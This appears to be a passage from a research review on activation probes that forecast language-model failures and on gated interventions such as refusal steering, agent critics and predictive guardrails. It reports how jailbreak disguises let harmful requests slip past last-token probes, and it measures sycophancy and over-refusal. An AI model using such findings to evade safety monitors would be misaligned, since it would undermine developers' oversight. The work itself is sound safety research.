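Most of these probes read a single token at the end of the prompt. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, found that this can miss harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a request to get past a model's safety training. Doda tested probes in the style of SafeSwitch on three models, using the same harmful requests with and without a disguise:

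| Share of requests flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Harmful, disguised | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The harmless requests sounded dangerous. Lowering the threshold would have caught more jailbreaks but flagged even more of these harmless requests. Making the probe larger did not reliably help.

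The evidence was often present earlier in the prompt. Doda could locate the original request inside 279 of the missed jailbreaks, and the same probe flagged the request in all 279, but its score had dropped by the last token. Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt flagged every jailbreak, but also every harmless request.

Doda then fitted a model to the sequence of activations across the user's text to test whether the sequence was more like those from harmful or harmless prompts. This flagged 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and 6% to 15% of the harmless requests. The test compared disguised harmful requests with undisguised harmless ones, so the method may partly have detected the disguise. It also did not forecast the reply, because the labels recorded only whether the request was harmful.

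Chrabąszcz and colleagues found a similar advantage in predicting the reply. They used activations from the prompt and written reasoning of seven reasoning models to forecast whether the final answer would be harmful. Probes that used only the last token averaged an AUROC of 0.72, while probes that used the highest value of each internal feature across all tokens averaged 0.925. This kind of pooling probably worked better than Doda's because the probes were trained with it, whereas Doda applied a probe trained on last tokens to every other token.

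The source of the labels mattered here too. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the last-token probes on the model's own judged replies instead of ready-made examples in a template, the average AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. At a threshold that flagged 5% of safe cases, the probes still caught only about 40% of cases where the written reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful.

### Forecasts with a limit on errors

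A probe can abstain when it is unsure. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes of this kind on the last input token. They used separate validation data to set each probe's confidence threshold, choosing the lowest level at which at least 90% of its forecasts were right. In use, the probe makes a forecast only above that threshold. Otherwise, the model carries on as normal.

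How often the probes made a forecast varied widely:

| Behaviour to forecast | Share of inputs with a forecast |
|---|---|
| Refusing malicious requests | 83% |
| Declining questions that have no answer | 15% and 44% on two datasets |
| Breaking a required data format (JSON) | Over 8% on two datasets, none on a third |
| Giving an answer with low confidence | About 4% |

The high figure for malicious requests is weaker evidence of forecasting than it seems, because Ashok and May had instructed the model to refuse such requests. A probe that only recognised them would usually predict the refusal correctly. The probes did worse when replies were long. They also couldn't forecast whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question correctly, which Ashok and May attribute to the model not having the relevant knowledge.

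The method draws on conformal prediction, which uses validation data to limit the average error rate on new inputs. The limit holds only if the new inputs are exchangeable with the validation data, roughly meaning that both come from the same source. Ashok and May set the threshold from the accuracy they observed on the validation data, which gives an estimate of the error rate rather than a strict limit. On the JSON task, accuracy fell as low as 84%, below the 90% target.

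The condition can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a model calibrated while answering alone and then deployed in a group, where it reads other models' answers first. The error limit set during calibration no longer applies in the group.

New tasks can cause the same problem. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) used a stricter method to calibrate probes in models that control robots. On familiar tasks, false alarms stayed within the limit in every run where the method had certified that limit. On unfamiliar tasks, they stayed within it in only 40% to 86% of runs, depending on the limit.

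### What a probe adds over text and output probabilities

A good forecast from activations is useful only if a signal that takes less computation can't match it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* therefore scores a probe by its margin over the better of two baselines, a text classifier and always guessing the most common outcome.

Probes often have only a small advantage over text classifiers before the model starts to reason. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to act or hold back, reports a slight advantage at that stage. After the model had written its reasoning, the probes did much better than a classifier that saw only the prompt. Part of that gain may come from the written reasoning, which a person or another model could also read.

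Results for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts, differ between models. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), a probe was about 15 percentage points more accurate than a text classifier for a Llama model but less accurate for a Falcon model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a text classifier given the finished replies came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of a probe for Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama.

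The model's output probabilities can also forecast its behavior with little compute, especially refusals. According to *SDialog* (2025), Llama 3 8B gives "I" a probability of 0.95 as the first token of its reply to harmful requests, because its refusals usually begin that way. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a score that adds up the first-token probabilities of common refusal openings. This score can be computed without training or generating a full reply, so it is a natural baseline for any probe that forecasts refusals.

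*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) compared a probe with both kinds of baseline. Its physics problems came in groups of four that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. The task was to forecast whether changing the detail would cut the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer by about 40% or more.

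The probe had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a classifier based on the words of the problem. But a classifier based on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty, scored 0.727. The difference between the probe's score and 0.727 was too small to distinguish from chance.

Without retraining, a version of the probe achieved an AUROC of 0.820 on 15 new groups of problems, but only 0.67 to 0.69 among problems with the same type of irrelevant detail. Much of the higher score therefore came from distinguishing between the types of problem the model had received.

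## When is a forecast of failure enough to decide whether to intervene?

A forecast of failure is enough if the deployer has only one intervention to consider, knows how often it fixes bad responses and spoils good ones, and can assume that both rates are the same for all inputs with the same risk. The deployer should then intervene whenever the risk exceeds a fixed threshold. A deployer can sometimes also use the forecast to choose between a mild intervention and a strong one, but it doesn't help when two inputs are equally likely to fail and need different remedies.

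### The disruption–recovery threshold

Let p be the probability that a response fails without the intervention, r the recovery rate and d the disruption rate. The intervention rescues a share p·r of all responses and spoils a share (1 − p)·d, so the success rate changes by:

gain = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The gain is positive when:

p > d/(r + d)

Suppose an intervention fixes half of all bad responses and spoils a tenth of the good ones. It raises the success rate only when the risk of a bad response is above a threshold of 0.10/0.60, or 17%. At a risk of 30%, intervening raises the success rate by 8 percentage points, while at 10% it lowers the rate by 4. An intervention that never spoils a good response has a threshold of zero, so the deployer could apply it to every input without a forecast.

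The formula treats a failure and a spoiled response as equally bad. If a failure is L times as bad, the threshold becomes d/(L·r + d). With L = 20, the threshold in the example drops from 17% to 1%. Anthropic's near-blanket block on biology questions follows the same logic.

The rule also requires p to be a calibrated probability. Halving all of a probe's scores would leave its AUROC unchanged, but the system would intervene too rarely.

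### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, set out this threshold and tested it on AI agents. A small language model, the critic, read each agent's steps as text and predicted whether the task would fail. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When the predicted risk exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (rollback) or added a warning to the agent's context.

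The researchers tried both measures with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, which made four versions. The table shows success rates without the critic, then the range across those four versions. HotPotQA has questions that require facts from several documents, GAIA has tasks for a general assistant, and ALFWorld simulates household chores in text.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
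|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% → 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% → 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

The critic never helped on HotPotQA or GAIA, and it nearly halved MiniMax's success rate on HotPotQA. Its clearest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld (p = 0.014).

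Vasudev and colleagues also estimated what rollback would achieve on HotPotQA if it applied only to runs that would otherwise fail. Combining that estimate with the measured success rates gives approximate values of r and d for each agent. The last row comes from the study's 50-task pilot on ALFWorld:

| Agent and benchmark | Failure rate (p) | Recovery (r) | Disruption (d) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
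| Qwen-3-8B, HotPotQA | 43% | 18% | 18% | 49% |
| GLM-4.7, HotPotQA | 30% | 16% | 9% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, HotPotQA | 36% | 11% | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen-3-8B, ALFWorld pilot | 89% | 12% | 56% | 82% |

On HotPotQA, all three agents had the same critic and intervention, but the threshold ranged from 36% to 81%. The agents differed mainly in how much an interruption disrupted them. In the ALFWorld pilot, rollback caused more than half of the runs that would have succeeded to fail, but it still raised the success rate by 4.7 points because so few runs would have succeeded without it.

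The pilot's figures are rough. A success rate of 10.7% is 16 successes in three runs of 50 tasks, so the disruption rate of 56% probably means nine of those 16. Sampling error in that rate alone would put the threshold anywhere from about 73% to 87%. On the full set of 202 tasks, rollback added only 1.1 to 2.1 points.

Chance also inflates both the recovery rate and the disruption rate. If an agent succeeded at random on 60% of attempts at every task, an intervention that did nothing would appear to have a recovery rate of 60% and a disruption rate of 40%. The threshold would be 40%, equal to the failure rate, so the formula would correctly give a gain of zero. But anyone who applied the same r and d to harder tasks would wrongly predict a benefit.

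Better forecasts would not have helped much. On HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded 51% of the time when the critic chose when to intervene, and 49% when the system intervened equally often but at random. A perfect forecast would have added 4 to 8 points, depending on the agent. Running each task twice and keeping the better attempt would have added 7 to 11 points.

### Choosing between a mild and a strong intervention

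A deployer with two interventions can compare their gains. Let intervention 1 be the stronger one, with higher rates of both recovery and disruption. The two gains are equal when:

p* = (d₁ − d₂)/((r₁ − r₂) + (d₁ − d₂))

Above p*, the stronger intervention is better. Take an invented cautionary instruction that fixes 40% of failures and spoils 5% of good responses, and an invented steering vector that fixes 80% and spoils 30%:

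| Risk of failure | Gain from instruction | Gain from steering | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3 points | −25 points | No action |
| 20% | +4 points | −8 points | Instruction |
| 60% | +22 points | +36 points | Steering |

The instruction is better than not intervening when the risk of failure is above 11%, and steering is better than the instruction above 38%. Between 27% and 38%, steering is better than not intervening but worse than the instruction, so a deployer who only checked whether steering helped would use it too often.

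A purely prognostic score can therefore produce a qualitative interaction, because the best option depends on the risk. But if one intervention has both a higher recovery rate and a lower disruption rate than the other, it is better at every level of risk. The mild option can be the best choice only if its threshold, d₂/(r₂ + d₂), is lower than the strong option's.

### Equal risk, different remedies

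These calculations assume that r and d don't vary with the marker once p is known. The assumption fails when equally risky responses go wrong for different reasons. For example, steering might fix an error caused by a popular misconception but not one caused by a missing fact.

The inputs most likely to fail may also not benefit most from an intervention, since they can be the hardest to fix. If an intervention spoils 10% of good responses and its recovery rate falls from 30% at a risk of 60% to 5% at a risk of 95%, the gain falls from 14 percentage points to about 4.

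Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, show how much a forecast can leave out. One of their examples concerns college students who may lack time because of a job, or lack the mathematics they need. Financial aid fixes the first problem and tutoring the second. Suppose that a student needs both time and mathematics to succeed, that each is missing independently in a quarter of students, and that the college can take one action per student. Out of 16 students, on average:

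- nine have both and will succeed;
- three lack only time;
- three lack only mathematics;
- one lacks both.

A perfect forecast identifies the seven students who will fail but not what help each one needs. Tutoring all seven rescues three. A survey that asks only about time predicts the outcome correctly for just 13 of the 16 students, but the college can use it to rescue six by giving aid to the four without time and tutoring the other 12. That plan takes 16 actions instead of seven. If actions are expensive, the college can skip the tutoring and give aid to the four, which still rescues three. The survey is therefore more useful than the perfect forecast whenever acting is worthwhile.

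Liu and colleagues prove a general version for outcomes and causes that are either present or absent. A perfect forecast is the best single measurement for choosing actions, whatever the drawbacks of each action, only if one action produces a good outcome in every case. Otherwise some other measurement does better. The theorem doesn't establish how much better, or whether anyone could make that measurement in practice. It also assumes that the decision-maker already knows how the causes determine the outcome, which developers of language models usually don't.

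If the only goal is to prevent harmful replies, refusal fixes nearly every failure, so a forecast of harmful replies is enough. If replies must also be useful, refusal no longer fixes every failure, and the forecast may not be enough.

### SafeSwitch

SafeSwitch, the two-probe system from Han and colleagues, uses a forecast to decide whether to intervene. In the main experiments, the probes read activations after the model has generated three tokens. If they forecast an unsafe reply, the system adds a "refusal head" to the model's output layer to make words typical of refusals more likely. The researchers trained this head on refusals with explanations, written by GPT-4.

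They compared SafeSwitch with the original model and with a version that left the refusal head on for every request. The table shows the percentage of requests answered on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, and on a set of harmless requests that sound harmful:

| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, always on | Harmful, SafeSwitch | Harmless, original | Harmless, always on | Harmless, SafeSwitch |
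|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 73.5 | 36.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 | 2.8 | 11.1 | 70.5 | 40.5 | 61.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 74.0 | 30.0 | 54.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 79.0 | 2.0 | 55.5 |

SafeSwitch kept most of the safety gain of an always-on refusal head and avoided much of the over-refusal. For Llama, the net changes correspond to a recovery rate of 89% and a disruption rate of 15%, compared with 96% and 50% for the always-on head. By the crossing formula, the always-on head would be better only if more than 83% of requests led to failures. On ordinary instructions, SafeSwitch lowered a quality score by 2 to 6 points, while the always-on head lowered it by 12 to 34.

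These results don't show that SafeSwitch does more than separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Its compliance probe is meant to do more, and the two-stage forecast predicted unsafe replies more accurately than a single probe trained to predict them directly. But the steering experiments don't include a version that uses the harmfulness probe alone. Such a version might score almost as well, because switching on the refusal head for a request the model would refuse anyway does little damage.

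Another experiment suggests that the recovery rate depends on the kind of request. When the researchers trained the refusal head only on requests from a different benchmark, TrustLLM, Llama answered 29.6% of the harmful SORRY-Bench requests instead of 6.6%, and the recovery rate fell from 89% to about 49%. A forecast of the original model's behavior can't predict this drop, because the original model was the same in both cases.

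### Other systems that steer selectively

CAST, the method in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), compares the prompt's activations with a "condition vector" once, before the model replies. If the similarity passes a threshold, the system adds a refusal vector at every token it generates. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which reimplemented CAST, the settings for this check are the ones that best sort harmful prompts from harmless ones in the training data.

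CAST's performance varies widely between studies. *Detecting What Queries Seek* (Luo, Wei and Zhao, 2026) found that CAST raised the share of jailbreaks that Gemma3-4B resisted from 44% to 99%, but cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 85% to 25%. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that CAST cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same test from 75% to 0.4%, and that the gate misclassified many of the problems as harmful requests. CAST is very sensitive to its settings, so these failures may partly reflect how the researchers tuned it.

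Luo and colleagues designed a more accurate gate, FFN-guided steering. It averages the output of a layer's feed-forward network (the part that processes each token separately) over the prompt and checks whether the result is closer to typical harmful or harmless prompts. Across three models, it resisted 97% to 98% of jailbreaks and lowered average performance on four tests of usefulness by about 2 points, compared with 4 to 22 points for CAST. Sorting prompts more accurately reduces disruption, but the gate doesn't estimate how well steering will work on a given prompt. This varies, as one type of jailbreak needed at least twice the steering strength of another.

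*AdaSteer* comes closer to predicting the effect of steering. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) took harmful requests that a model had answered, steered the model on each one at several strengths and recorded the strength at which it refused. They then fitted a line that predicts the required strength from a request's activations. They also used a second steering vector that pushes the model toward answering, and fitted its strength in the same way on harmless requests that the model had refused.

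The training labels therefore describe how each input responded to steering, which a harmfulness label can't do. On Qwen2.5-7B, AdaSteer raised the average share of attacks resisted from 41% to 92%, while the share of harmless requests answered fell from 95% to 91%. The main ablations remove or replace one of the two vectors but don't compare adaptive strengths with the best fixed strengths for the same vectors, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from adjusting the strength to each input. AdaSteer can also sharply reduce performance on unfamiliar inputs. When Kwon and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 83% to 7%.

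ALTSTEER aims instead to make refusals more helpful. Its gate measures how closely the prompt's activations align with the model's refusal direction, averaged over all layers, and steers when the alignment is positive. It therefore tends to act when the model is already likely to refuse. On Llama, refusal rates on four sets of harmful requests stayed within about one point of the original, and scores on harmless tasks barely changed. The share of replies to harmful requests that offered a safe alternative rose from 22% to 61%, but the share that offered an alternative containing unsafe material also rose, from about 2% to 13%. A failure forecast would not be much use for this intervention, because most of the replies it is meant to improve are already safe.

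The clearest evidence that a gate can do more than separate harmful requests from harmless ones comes from models that process both images and text. *SafeRI*, by Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes a probe that reads activations at every token of the reply and switches on a small safety module when the risk exceeds 0.8. They tested the probe on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt, so it could not tell the replies apart by recognising a harmful prompt. It caught 92% of the unsafe replies, and 88.5% of its alarms were correct.

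On Qwen3.5-9B, the gated module raised the average safety score from 86.6 to 88.9 and left general ability almost unchanged (67.9 before, 67.6 after). Leaving the module on all the time raised safety slightly more, to 89.4, but cut general ability to 60.4. However, the probe only forecasts failure, and the test doesn't show whether it can distinguish replies that the module will fix from those that it won't.

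### Recovery and disruption on similar prompts

Most of these studies measure safety and usefulness on very different prompts. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, compared them on similar ones. They collected 50 harmful requests that each model had actually answered, then generated 19 harmful variants of each and 10 harmless prompts with similar wording or structure. The net changes in refusals imply the following rates:

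| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, recovery | Llama-3.1-8B, disruption | Gemma-3-4B, recovery | Gemma-3-4B, disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on steering | 83% | 51% | 84% | 71% |
| CAST | 73% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| AdaSteer | 83% | 33% | 85% | 12% |
| AlphaSteer | 82% | 24% | 58% | 4% |

AlphaSteer learns an adjustment that is meant to leave the activations of harmless prompts unchanged. On Gemma, it is milder than AdaSteer. If these rates held at every level of risk, a deployer should do nothing below a risk of about 6%, use AlphaSteer up to about 23% and use AdaSteer above that. On Llama, AdaSteer would become the better choice only at a risk of around 90%, so the deployer would gain little from having both.

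General tests can miss this kind of disruption. CAST lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only 0.07 points, even though the share of similar harmless prompts the model answered fell by 26 points.

### Forecasts of an agent's next steps

Some guardrails for AI agents forecast the consequences of each proposed action and use the forecast to decide whether to allow it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this approach with forecasts written by a language model. They compared agents that had no forecasts, agents that could consult them, and agents whose actions had to pass a forecast-based check. The table gives scores out of 100 on digital office tasks:

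| Agent | Safety, no forecast | Safety, optional | Safety, mandatory | Completion, no forecast | Completion, optional | Completion, mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

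Mandatory checks made all four agents safer on the digital tasks, though GLM and GPT completed less of their work. On simulated household tasks, the checks raised the share that Gemini completed safely from 20% to 33% but lowered it for the other three agents. The checks also increased token use about sixfold on the digital tasks and threefold on the household ones.

The safety gains didn't depend on the forecasts being right. When the researchers replaced the feedback to Qwen with irrelevant text, its safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Reversing the forecasts raised the safety score to 90.1 but cut task completion to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a useless forecast can look valuable if only safety is measured.

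More accurate information about the next step didn't solve the problem either. The researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave Qwen feedback based on what happened. Safety was 84.7 and completion was 78.3, both slightly lower than with ordinary forecasts, because an action that was safe in itself could still come before a violation later in the task.

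## Can failures that are visible in the activations be corrected there?

Current methods correct only a minority of the failures that are visible in the activations, and many spoil about as many good responses as they fix bad ones. Several studies from 2026, mostly on medical questions, pushed a model's activations in a direction found by a probe that detects wrong answers, and saw little or no net benefit. Systems that use activations to decide when to intervene, or to choose between possible continuations, have had somewhat better results.

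### A medical triage test

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of correcting a model's mistakes in medical triage. They used 400 short patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard that needed action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model, flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

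The probe classified about 96% of cases correctly, while the model's replies were right in 70%. Comparing these accuracies is fairer than using the 53-point gap that Basu and colleagues describe between the model's knowledge and its actions, because that figure subtracts a detection rate from an AUROC.

Even that gap is probably overstated. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones came from real patient records. A probe that detected only this difference in origin would have an AUROC of 0.83 and an accuracy of 80%. The probe in the study did better, so it also picked up something about the hazards. The researchers also counted a hazard as flagged only if the model's reply contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call your doctor". With a broader list, the model's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%.

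They tried the following interventions:

- **Concept steering** used a different model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts that a user can turn up or down.
- **Feature steering** used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into thousands of simpler features. The researchers held 20 hazard-related features at the level typical of detected hazards.
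- **Activation patching** added a vector pointing from the average missed hazard to the average detected one.
- **The separator vector** followed nearly the same recipe, one layer later.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards disrupted | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts turned off | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) | −8 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high typical level | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) | −5 |
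| Random concepts turned off | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) | −3 |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Random autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) | 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | +11 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | 0 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) | 0 |
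| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 (4%) | 9 of 65 (14%) | −6 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) | +15 |

Concept steering did more harm than good and was no better than changing random concepts. Its best setting turned the hazard concepts off, which should make hazards harder to detect.

Changing the autoencoder features had no effect. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But changing random features had no effect either, even though the method also replaces the activations with an imperfect reconstruction, which might be expected to have some effect by itself. The intervention may therefore not have worked as intended.

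The separator vector did best. At strength 5 it had a net gain of 10 cases, while a random direction had a net loss of 6, so the vector probably did more than disturb the model in a general way. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10.

The gain of 15 cases may still be an overestimate, because the researchers built the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on. Some corrections may have been only changes of wording. About half of the "missed" hazards counted as missed only under the narrow list of phrases, so steering could correct a case by turning "contact the patient's healthcare provider" into "call your doctor". The paper also doesn't report how steering affected the benign cases. If steering caused false alarms in 15 of those 256 cases (6%), it would have added as many errors as it removed.

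### Wrong answers that steering did not fix

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, had even less success. They tried to correct wrong answers to trivia questions in seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. For each model, they pushed the activations along the probe's direction at six strengths, three of them in reverse. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any answers.

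This was a weak test. The push applied to only one layer and one token position, and the probes had AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.73. In the five largest models, output confidence was a better detector than the probe. The two smallest models answered only 10% and 13% of the questions correctly, so they probably lacked most of the facts they needed, and a vector that is the same for every question can't supply them. A correction rate of exactly zero is also odd, because even a useless disturbance usually fixes a few answers by chance, as the random directions did in the triage test. The push may have been too weak to change the answers, or so strong that it garbled them.

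In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied failures that ought to be easier to correct. In these cases, Llama-3.1-8B answered a medical exam question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but got it wrong in others after a long chain of reasoning, which Liu calls overthinking. A probe distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

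Liu then tried 29 versions of steering with fixed vectors, mostly on a test set of 1,273 questions. None produced a statistically significant improvement. The table shows a selection, along with a small neural network that Liu trained to adjust the activations differently for each input:

| Intervention | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector for the detected type of failure | 32% | 17% | −0.2 points |
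| Same, built from the end of the prompt | 35% | 16% | +1.6 points |
| Direction from the overthinking probe | 36% | 16% | +1.5 points |
| Same, at twice the strength | 34% | 22% | −3.8 points |
| Vector shared by all types of failure | 28% | 34% | −12.1 points |
| Trained network | 33% | 12% | +2.8 points |

All of these corrected roughly a third of the wrong answers, and they differed mainly in how many right answers they made wrong. Steering therefore seems to have changed answers in both directions on questions where the model was unsure, rather than fixing particular mistakes.

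Broken software did not cause the failure, since steering with the same code raised refusals from 4 to 9 on 50 borderline prompts. But each test had only about a 20% chance of detecting an improvement of 2.5 points, so some versions may have had a small benefit. The trained network's gain was significant (p = 0.025), which suggests that a correction tailored to each input can do better than a fixed vector, though nobody has repeated the result.

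*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) also studied medical questions but targeted individual neurons. Probes detected wrong answers in four models with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. Yet steering the neurons most associated with wrong answers changed the output little more than steering random neurons did. Targeted steering did not differ significantly from controls in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some of these tests included fewer than 50 wrong answers and could easily have missed a real effect.

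In two of the models, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the failures were also harder to detect from the activations than the AUROCs suggest. The researchers pooled four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron, for example, got 74% of the questions wrong in one dataset and 5% in another. A score based only on which dataset a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.77 for Meditron and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA, compared with 0.80 and 0.77 for the probes. When the researchers trained and tested these models' probes within a single exam dataset, the AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.61. For Llama-3.1-8B they were 0.79 and 0.86, so the contrast between detecting failures and controlling them is more convincing for that model.

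### Why a visible failure can resist correction

A probe can use any signal that accompanies a failure, whether or not that signal reflects the cause. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and inserted an error into an earlier step. Their probes detected the error with an AUROC above 0.98 but predicted whether it would make the final answer wrong no better than chance (0.47 to 0.53).

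When the system had the model redo the corrupted step, the probe fired in 32–39% of cases, down from 96–100%, but the answers did not become more accurate. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal was not the immediate cause of the wrong answers. A simpler explanation is that correcting the step could have raised accuracy only slightly. The models solved only 23–31% of the problems without the inserted error, and the error lowered their accuracy by 4 to 8 points.

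A second possibility is that the direction is right but the intervention is poorly tuned. Basu and colleagues' separator vector did not help at strength 1 and worked best at strength 10, while doubling the strength of Liu's probe direction turned a small gain into a loss. Timing could also matter. At the end of the prompt, Liu's probe could barely distinguish overthinking from other failures (54% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%), so the relevant signal appears mostly while the model is writing. Steering at a constant strength from the first token therefore starts before there is much to correct.

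The information may also be present without influencing the reply. Basu and colleagues looked for signs of this by checking how highly the model ranked words such as "emergency" and "ambulance" as its next word. These words ranked very low at every layer, even for hazards the model went on to flag. This is weak evidence because a reply would rarely begin with such a word.

Liu proposes a related explanation: the direction for overthinking overlaps with directions the model needs for ordinary reasoning. About 88% of the overthinking direction (measured by squared length) lies along a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones in general, so pushing along it would disturb good reasoning as well as bad. The refusal direction, which Liu could steer, has almost no such overlap. That fits the explanation, but two directions are too few to show that overlap predicts whether steering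 will work.

### Testing whether the model uses a direction

Before steering along a probe's direction, a developer can check whether the model uses that direction. *Probing is not enough* proposes a three-part audit. The first part checks whether the probe relies on superficial features of the text. The second removes the direction from the activations to see whether the behaviour depends on it (necessity), and the third pushes the activations along the direction to see whether the behaviour changes (sufficiency).

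If v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the necessity check replaces each activation vector h with:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

Ablating a direction v removes whatever the activations contain along v and leaves the rest unchanged. If the behaviour stays the same, the model probably wasn't using v at that layer. Steering can't show this, because a strong enough push along an unused direction might still change the output. Suppose the harmful prompts in a training set are all informal and the harmless ones formal. A vector built from the difference would partly encode formality, and ablating it might remove the formality without changing the model's response to harm.

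Liu ran a version of this check on the overthinking direction. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect on average. The model therefore seems to use the direction, or something that overlaps with it, to reach correct answers. But steering along it didn't correct the failures, so passing the necessity check doesn't guarantee a useful intervention.

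Failing the check isn't conclusive either, because the model may store the same information elsewhere. Vankadaru and colleagues found that 500 randomly chosen neurons detected wrong answers almost as well as their best probe.

The check is unnecessary if the probe only decides when to use another intervention. Similarly, doctors use KRAS status to decide whether to prescribe cetuximab without trying to change the KRAS gene.

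### SingProbe's partial repairs

Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a system of this kind. Its medical version, SingProbe-Med, reads the activations of a medical model with 100 billion parameters as it writes. If the probes indicate that the reply is heading for a harmful error, the system adjusts the model's scores for the next token. It does this with a second copy of the model, which Ant Group trained to make medical errors:

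adjusted score = normal score + α × (normal score − error-prone score)

This lowers the probability of words that the error-prone copy ranks highly. The system chooses only among the normal model's top 50 or 100 candidates, so the error-prone copy can't introduce words that are implausible under the normal model.

Ant Group compared replies to the same prompts with and without the system. One version kept adjusting the scores until a release condition ended the intervention, while the other stopped after 64 tokens at most. The first two rows of the table give percentages of the replies that originally contained an error, and the last row gives percentages of those that were originally safe:

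| Change in the reply | Full version, all | Full version, triggered | 64-token version, all | 64-token version, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error to safe | 12.58% | 15.22% | 11.72% | 14.17% |
| Error to safe or uncertain | 25.03% | 30.27% | 24.30% | 29.39% |
| Safe to uncertain or error | 1.84% | 6.78% | 2.53% | 9.32% |

The system repairs some errors, but most remain. If repairing one reply counts as much as spoiling another, the threshold formula implies that the full version is worthwhile only when more than about 13% of the model's original replies contain an error.

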